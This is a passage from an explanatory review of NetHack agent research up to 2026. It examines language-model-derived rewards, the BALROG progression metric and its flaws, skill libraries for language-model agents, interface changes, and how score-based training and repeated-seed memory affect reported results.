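MaestroMotif also managed some tasks with several parts. In 7.9% of games, it found the Gnomish Mines, ate there after becoming hungry, then climbed out and reached the Oracle's level. The other methods that took instructions in words never did this.

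These tasks measure progress more directly than the score does, because the agent has to reach particular places. The researchers also tested several agents trained for score, including one that learned by imitating an expert. These agents collected many points but rarely reached the same places or traded. The trading results are weak evidence about the score's quality as a reward, since the designers had built a Merchant skill and then tested whether agents could trade. The depth results are stronger evidence, because descending does earn points. However, all the tasks belong to the early game, and an agent that reaches the Oracle's level in 29% of games is still far from winning.

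### Learning the reward during play

Motif needs a collection of messages before training can begin. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) object in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* that researchers often won't have one. The easiest way to collect varied messages is to train an agent on a reward that already works, and Motif used the score for this even when it was being tested on a different task.

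The ONI system labels messages while the agent is learning. The agent plays about 30,000 steps a second, while a language model on a separate machine labels new messages as fast as it can. It labels at most about 0.04% of what the agent sees, but many messages recur. The simplest version of ONI stores each label in a table and gives a reward of 1 whenever a message marked "helpful" appears. A second version trains a small network on the labels, so that it can also label messages the language model hasn't reached. A third ranks pairs of messages, as Motif does.

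The second version matched Motif on the score task and on two tasks that required reaching deeper staircases, and came fairly close on the Oracle task. Zheng and colleagues knew about the hallucination trick but kept the original Oracle task for completeness, so an agent could succeed at it without finding the Oracle.

Agents trained on ONI's reward alone were also measured on experience level, dungeon level, gold and the number of places explored. The second version beat Motif on three of the four. These measures give a fuller picture than score, but an agent can do well on all four without passing any of the milestones on the way to the Amulet.

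### How much the language model contributes

A language model needs some knowledge of NetHack to judge the game's messages. When Klissarov and colleagues asked an older model, FLAN-T5 XXL, about NetHack, it described the game as a first-person shooter. Llama 2 had far more knowledge of the game, but it described winning as taking the Amulet to the surface, which leaves out the Planes and the altar. It also tended to favor longer messages. Such mistakes matter little on the first few levels, where opening doors and killing newts usually helps, but they could matter more later in the game.

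Larger versions of Llama 2 produced better agents on the harder staircase task and the Oracle task. Zheng and colleagues made a similar comparison with Llama 3.1 and found no significant difference between its 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions on the score and Oracle tasks. A small recent model may encode all the knowledge these early levels require.

Another experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that much of the benefit at this stage doesn't depend on a language model's understanding of the messages. They built a reward that measured how closely the words of a message resembled those of a written goal, with a bonus that favoured messages new to the current game. Agents trained on it matched or nearly matched those trained with Motif and ONI. The method failed when the goal required more understanding. It produced nearly the same agent whether the goal was to collect gold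 without killing monsters or to kill monsters without collecting gold, while ONI produced two different agents.

Motif could also follow instructions about how to play, but unevenly. Compared with an agent whose instructions contained no such hints, a request for combat raised the number of kills by 150%, and a request for gold raised the amount collected by 106%. A request to go down the dungeon increased descents by only 17%. Going deeper requires surviving as well as finding stairs, so a preference for descending isn't enough on its own.

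The score also remained in the instructions given to language models. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) still prompted its language model to prefer NetHack agents that maximise the score. Klissarov and colleagues came closer to asking for progress in their version without hints, because Llama 2 had to work out the goal of the game itself, but they tested that version on the score task and judged it by the points it earned.

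## Measures of progress other than score, and language-model agents, 2024–2026

Even the work on rewards from language models, such as Motif, mostly judged agents by their score. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) introduced an alternative in *BALROG*, which tests language models on six games, of which NetHack is the hardest, and gives each NetHack game a percentage called progression. They decided against score because it is a poor guide to how close a player is to winning: people win with anything from a few hundred thousand to several million points. Three of them, Cupiał, Wołczyk and Kuciński, had also worked on the fine-tuning study that called score a reliable proxy for progress.

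### From human games to a percentage

The percentages come from the human games in the NetHack Learning Dataset. For each game, Paglieri and colleagues noted the deepest dungeon level, the highest experience level and whether the player won. For every dungeon level, they then worked out what share of the games that reached it ended in a win, and they did the same for every experience level. If an agent's game reaches dungeon level $d$ and experience level $x$, its progression is

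$$\text{progression} = \max\bigl(p_D(d),\ p_X(x)\bigr)$$

where $p_D(d)$ is the share of wins among human games that reached dungeon level $d$, and $p_X(x)$ is the share among those that reached experience level $x$. By convention, a character that never gets past level 1 on either scale has 0%, and an ascension is 100%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, gives the ranges as 1 to 50 for dungeon levels and 1 to 30 for experience levels.

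Every winner has to go down at least to level 45, so the number of wins is the same for every dungeon level above that. With $W$ wins in total and $N_d$ games that reached level $d$,

$$p_D(d) = \frac{W}{N_d}$$

and only $N_d$ changes from one level to the next. Progression therefore measures how few people get as far as the agent did. The dataset has about 22,000 wins in 1,511,228 games, or 1.46%. If the curves come straight from these counts, a progression of 14.6% means that about one human game in ten got that far. The same is roughly true of experience levels, since nearly all winners pass through the lower ones.

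#### One game worked through

Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, played the best single game in the BALROG study. It received a picture of the screen along with a text description, and reached dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. Over its five games with this interface, the model averaged 0.48%, with a standard error of 0.48. For five games, these two numbers can be equal only if four of the games had a progression of zero. The calculation must therefore have gone as follows:

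1. Look up dungeon level 3 on one curve and experience level 4 on the other.
2. Keep the larger value, which must be about 5 × 0.48 = 2.4%.
3. Average it with four zeros to get 0.48%.

About 61% of human games got at least as far, by the ratio above (1.46 ÷ 2.4). If the character gained its experience level by fighting, its score was between 420 and 740 points, plus any gold. That is about 0.01% of the average winner's score, so readers may take 2.4% to mean much more progress than it does.

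#### The first step counts most

Every winner leaves level 1, so a character that reaches level 2 gets at least 1.46%, while one that stays on level 1 without gaining an experience level gets 0%. Three other models in the study also had exactly one game above zero, which got about 1.75% or 1.85% and so fits this estimate. The percentage then rises slowly, from 1.46% to only 2.4% for an agent that does better than the weakest 39% of human games.

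This makes low averages hard to interpret. An agent that took one staircase and then died in every game would average about 1.5%. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model in the 2024 study, averaged 1.57%. Unless the paper also gives the levels reached, readers can't tell from such an average whether the agent usually made a little progress or occasionally made more.

### Can an agent raise its progression without getting closer to winning?

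Progression uses win rates from human players, most of whom prepared before they went deep. Suppose that 100 people reach dungeon level 20. Ninety arrive well equipped and 22 of them win, while the other ten dive there with weak characters and all die. An agent that reaches level 20 then gets the overall win rate of 22%, whether it arrives well equipped or at experience level 3. Cupial's *NetHack Progression Metric* describes the measure as a "probability of winning derived from actual human data". That is accurate for a person picked at random from those who got that far, but it may not hold for an agent that got there in a different way.

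Taking the larger of the two values makes this worse, because winning requires both strength and depth. The in-game score counts both, but an agent can raise its progression while neglecting one of them entirely. A strong character on dungeon level 10 also gets no more than a weak one there, unless its experience level gives the larger value. The metric could instead use the win rate for each combination of dungeon level and experience level, so that a weak character on dungeon level 20 would be compared with weak characters that human players took there. Some combinations would match few human games, so the estimates would be less certain.

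Camping can also raise progression. Unlike the score, though, progression rises more and more slowly for a character that keeps killing weak monsters, because each new experience level takes longer to reach.

Depth also tracks progress toward the Amulet incompletely. Descending the Gnomish Mines raises the dungeon level even though they are a side branch. Completing the quest, collecting the objects needed to enter the Sanctum, and carrying the Amulet back up add nothing to measured progress until the agent ascends, when it jumps to 100%. Counting achievements, as the Challenge organisers proposed, would cover some of these steps. No current agent gets far enough for most of them to matter, so for now the more serious weakness is that depth rewards diving.

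### Language models that knew the rules and broke them

Paglieri and colleagues gave each model a text description of its surroundings, a map made of keyboard characters, and its last 16 observations. The model replied with one command at a time. Of the 13 models that played with text alone, seven averaged exactly 0% over five games. Going down a staircase or gaining an experience level would have counted as progress, so those models apparently did neither in any game.

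Several failures came from elementary mistakes that the models could explain or had been warned about. Paglieri and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing" gap. Models often walked up the stairs on level 1 soon after the game began, which takes the character out of the dungeon and ends the game. When the researchers asked about this in a separate conversation, the models correctly answered that leaving was a terrible idea. GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it could explain the danger when asked. Models also died from overeating after the instructions had warned them against it.

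Language models start with much of the information in the encyclopedia but have trouble turning it into a long series of correct moves. Neural agents trained from scratch had plenty of practice, but they started with no knowledge of NetHack.

### Keystrokes and coded skills

One explanation for the gap is that language models have to make too many small decisions. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* tested this in September 2026 by giving 14 models three sets of actions. In the first, the model chose single game commands and keystrokes. In the second, it chose from CodeHack, a library of 78 skills, such as exploring the level, fighting a nearby monster or going down the stairs, all written as ordinary computer code. The third set combined the first two.

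A skill keeps acting until it finishes, gets stuck, or something alarming happens, such as the character losing hit points. The model then chooses again. An agent that uses these skills is a hybrid, like RAPH in the 2021 Challenge. RAPH used hand-written rules to decide what to do and a network to fight, whereas this kind of agent uses a language model to decide what to do and hand-written code to fight and explore.

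Averaged over the 14 models, skills raised progression from 0.69% to 1.98%, mean score from 84 to 318 and mean dungeon level from 1.19 to 2.88. They also cut the average cost of a game by 86%, because the models had to make about a fifth as many decisions. GPT-5 had the best results of the 14. The table shows its results along with others that matter for comparing the two measures:

| Model | Actions | Games | Progression | Mean score | Mean dungeon level |
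|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Skills | 32 | 4.64% | 1,279 | 5.73 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | Both | 64 | 3.65% | 523 | 4.52 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | Skills | 64 | 3.41% | 529 | 4.28 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Skills | 64 | 3.21% | 569 | 4.06 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Both | 64 | 3.16% | 583 | 3.89 |
| GPT-5 | Keystrokes | 32 | 1.78% | 233 | 1.50 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Keystrokes | 64 | 1.45% | 171 | 1.05 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Skills | 64 | 1.05% | 54 | 1.86 |
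| Llama-3.3-70B | Keystrokes | 64 | 0.76% | 80 | 1.05 |

All these games used a human Valkyrie, one of the easiest characters, and lasted at most 5,000 steps. The Challenge gave agents a random role and up to a million steps, so the two sets of scores can't be compared directly.

A fixed library of skills can't cover every situation. In one game, a guard found GPT-5 in a bank vault and demanded that it drop its gold, but the library had no skill for that. After several failed attempts with other skills, GPT-5 used single keystrokes to drop all 650 gold pieces, walked out along the guard's corridor and went back to using skills. AutoAscend's programmers had written a rule for this situation. GPT-5 found the solution itself, though slowly, because it had access to lower-level commands.

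Cost also limits what these experiments can establish. A game that GPT-5 played with keystrokes cost about $50, compared with $6.44 for a game with skills. The 1,000 games that Küttler and colleagues recommended in 2020 would have cost about $50,000 with keystrokes. Most language-model results therefore come from five to 64 games, so small differences between results mean little.

#### Where progression and score disagree

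The 42 combinations of model and action set rank in almost the same order by progression as by score, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean identical orders. Progression also doesn't distinguish good agents from bad ones more sharply than score does. The gap between GPT-5 with skills and GPT-5 with keystrokes is about seven standard errors on both measures.

Most of the disagreements between progression and score are within the margin of error. For example, with skills alone, Qwen-3.5-27B had higher progression than Gemma-4-31B but a lower score. Adding keystrokes raised Qwen's progression slightly and lowered its score, and did the reverse for Gemma.

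Score and progression disagree most clearly on the last two rows of the table. Gemma-4-E2B, a small model, scored 54 points with skills, 43 of them from its mean depth of 1.86. The other 11 points amount to fewer than three experience points a game, so its characters hardly fought. Llama-3.3-70B with keystrokes almost never left level 1 but earned about 77 points there, probably by killing weak monsters. Llama ranks higher by score and Gemma by progression, and both gaps are about two standard errors.

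An agent can gain progression by walking downstairs with a character as weak as it was at the start, as Gemma did, or gain score by staying where it is, as Llama did. Neither agent was making real progress in the game, so their conflicting results don't settle which measure is better.

In Piterbarg and colleagues' test, the AutoAscend bot averaged 8,556 points and dungeon level 3.10, while GPT-5 with skills averaged 1,279 points and level 5.73. AutoAscend scored nearly seven times as much, but GPT-5 went more than two levels deeper. The comparison isn't fair, because AutoAscend played random roles and had much more time to collect points. AutoAscend might also lead on progression, because its stronger characters reach experience level 8 before they go downstairs, and many human players never reach that level.

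### Menus that older agents could not see

Another advantage of language models over earlier neural agents is that they read the game's text. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* (2026) argues that the usual ways of connecting neural networks to NLE hid information that a player needs.

NetHack opens a menu when the character picks something up from a pile, takes an item out of a bag or casts a spell. Many networks received the map, the character's statistics and the message line, but not the menu. Their input left out the choices and often gave no sign that a menu was open, so a key chosen to move the character north might act on the menu instead.

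Item prompts caused a subtler problem because they list items only by letter. The prompt for throwing, for example, might show "abh". The agent has to match those letters with the items in its inventory, which many agents couldn't see without opening another menu. These agents also couldn't see their role directly, and had to infer from their equipment and statistics whether they were playing a Valkyrie or a Tourist.

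The proposed interface changes four things:

1. The agent receives the words of any open menu and chooses "option 1" or "option 2" instead of having to find the right letter.
2. When the game asks for an item, the program looks up the letters and shows the agent the items themselves.
3. The agent always sees its inventory.
4. The program looks up the character's role, race and alignment at the start of the game and keeps them in view.

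The researchers tested several changes on small MiniHack levels. In one, the agent had to pick up the gem named "pick me up" from a pile of two. In another, it wore a ring that protected it from either fire or cold and had to choose its opponents accordingly. Agents with the new interface learned these tasks. In the full game, all the changes together were only a modest improvement over the old interface.

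In the older comparisons between symbolic bots and neural agents, AutoAscend had code to read menus and inventories, so its lead over a network without that information was partly due to the extra information. But the modest gain in the full game suggests that hidden menus explain only a small part of the lead, at least on the first few levels. In 2021, KakaoBrain gave its networks item descriptions and a choice of valid targets, and still finished behind three symbolic bots. The interface might matter more on deeper levels, where success depends on using the right item at the right moment.

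Comparisons between language models and older networks need caution. A model that receives the inventory in English and can choose a skill called "descend stairs" faces an easier task than a network that must choose individual keystrokes. The language model may score higher or reach a deeper level because of the text descriptions and skills that programmers built for it.

### Score as a reward in 2026

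Researchers have been quicker to stop reporting score alone than to stop training on it. In EnvCommons' *NetHack*, a 2026 training environment for language models, the goal is to maximise the in-game score. After each keystroke, the model receives the change in score as its reward, as in the 2020 score task. A game can last a million keystrokes. The environment has 1,000 numbered dungeons, all for training, and no separate test set. Küttler and colleagues found that 1,000 dungeons were enough to prevent most memorisation, but they checked this on dungeons the agents had never seen.

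*Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* objects to this kind of reward because the score has no limit, so a perfect score-maximiser always has a reason to keep playing instead of winning. Limiting the length of the game doesn't remove the problem. The change in score probably includes nothing for the ascension itself, so an agent that wins early misses the points it could have earned in the remaining steps.

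Progression would be a poor replacement as a reward because agents would so rarely receive it. With 50 dungeon levels and 30 experience levels, progression can rise at most 78 times before the win, even in a game of hundreds of thousands of steps. The researchers instead propose NLE's scout reward, which agents receive for uncovering new squares. They report that agents trained on it went further into the dungeon and didn't linger on the early levels.

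They argue that scout reward is finite, because a map has 21 × 79 = 1,659 squares and the dungeon has a limited number of levels. Once an agent had seen everything, it could earn only a bonus for ascending. To see everything, it would also have to reach the Astral Plane, which has the altar needed to ascend.

That describes an agent that plays perfectly, but the evidence from weaker agents is less encouraging. Küttler and colleagues' scout agents went about as deep as their score-trained agents but had weaker characters. An agent can earn scout reward by running through a level and dying on the next one. The new interface modestly improved the scout reward, but the agents had trained to increase that reward, so the improvement isn't independent evidence of progress.

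#### What training on score did to progression

*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* includes a more direct test. The researchers trained two small language models with the change in score as the reward, then also measured progression and depth. The results for Qwen-3.5-4B were:

| Actions | Training | Mean score | Progression | Mean dungeon level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes | None | 36 | 0.29% | 1.17 |
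| Keystrokes | On score | 335 | 1.94% | 1.54 |
| Skills | None | 216 | 1.49% | 2.45 |
| Skills | On score | 675 | 4.36% | 5.51 |
| Skills | Imitation, then score | 1,016 | 5.25% | 5.86 |

With keystrokes, the agent's score rose ninefold, but it went only about a third of a level deeper. Depth accounts for 27 of its 335 points. If the rest all came from kills, the agent earned about 77 experience points, nearly enough for experience level 4. Its progression also rose, from 0.29% to 1.94%, because a higher experience level counts even if the character stays near the top of the dungeon. The progression figures alone don't show that the agent mostly learned to fight on the first two levels.

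With skills instead of keystrokes, the same reward led the agent three levels deeper, probably because a single decision to go downstairs can earn 50 points. With keystrokes, the agent has to make a long series of correct moves to the staircase before it gets those points, so it is harder to learn which moves earned them. Training on score can therefore teach an agent either to descend or to fight near the entrance, depending on which actions it has. The 5,000-step limit may also have encouraged descent, since an agent with little time can't collect many points by waiting for monsters.

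For the last row of the table, the researchers first trained the small model to imitate 1,024 games played by the larger Gemma-4-31B, then trained it on score. It roughly matched GPT-5, a much larger model that had the same skills but no such training. The small model had slightly higher progression (5.25% against 4.64%) and GPT-5 had a higher score (1,279 against 1,016), but both differences are within the margin of error.

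### Memory, repeated attempts and the highest results

A NetHack game produces far more text than a language model can attend to at once. In *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a program records every action in a log file, along with the agent's plan and the resulting screen. The agent can search this file with ordinary programming tools, for example to find every time it lost hit points. Because the record is complete, the agent never has to decide in advance what will be worth remembering.

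The researchers tested this with two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Each agent played five games in a row from the same random seed, with up to 20,000 actions per game, and kept its log from one game to the next. Comparison agents without the log also played five games each, but could write notes for themselves.

The researchers averaged the highest progression from each set of five games, using 10 sets for GPT-5.6 and 15 for Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. Kimi K3 averaged 11.3% with the log and 5.1% without it. The log made only a modest difference in the first game, when the agents had no earlier games to consult.

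These percentages are not comparable with the averages from BALROG. Taking the best of several games raises the result even if the agent learns nothing. An agent with a 20% chance of a good game has a 67% chance of at least one in five attempts, because

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

The agents without the log had the same number of attempts, so the number of attempts can't explain the difference between the two groups. The repeated seed is a bigger problem, because an agent that starts in the same dungeon again can check its log for where it found the stairs or what killed it. Küttler and colleagues' testing rules for NLE were meant to prevent this. The people in BALROG's human data also didn't get five attempts at one dungeon, so the link between progression and the chance of winning is weaker here. Giving the agent its old log but a new dungeon would show how much it had learned about NetHack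 in general.

The highest results for single games are easier to compare. Another system, Glyphbox, gives a language model commands for finding paths and exploring automatically, and lets it keep notes. Fox and colleagues report its best result, from 37 games by GPT-5.2, along with the best game in the released results from BALROG's public leaderboard. That game was by GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI released in September 2026. The last column of the table estimates what share of human games got at least as far, from the 1.46% win rate in the full human dataset:

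| Agent | How the game was chosen | Progression | Human games that got as far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, BALROG's 2024 study | Best of 5 | 2.4% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 with Glyphbox | Best of 37 | 12.56% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra, BALROG leaderboard | Best of 5 | 20.61% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 with PRO-LONG | Best first game of 10 | 25.66% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 with PRO-LONG | Best over all sets of five games | 37.9% | 4% |
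| GPT-5.6 with PRO-LONG | Best over all sets of five games | 40.8% | 4% |

GPT-6 Astra's progression of 20.61% means that its game reached a dungeon level or experience level that roughly one human game in fourteen reaches, not that it had a one-in-five chance of winning. Each entry is the best of a different number of games, so we can't tell from the table which agent is best on average. Fox and colleagues give no in-game scores for these games, so we can't check whether ranking them by score would produce the same order.

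None of these results is a win, which would count as 100%. Fox and colleagues note that a successful game often takes tens of thousands of actions, so their limit of 20,000 may have been too low for even an agent that played well to win. Their comparison includes GPT-6 Astra, so it covers models up to September 2026. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, from the same month, concludes that its own agents do not come close to solving the game, but the newest OpenAI model it tested was GPT-5, by then several generations old. All these agents play NetHack 3.6 through NLE. Earlier bots did win, BotHack in 2015 on an older version with easier tricks, and SWAGGINZZZ in 2019 by predicting the random numbers. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* overlooks both wins when it claims that no non-human agent has ever ascended.

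GPT-6 Astra's result is low compared with its performance elsewhere. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.
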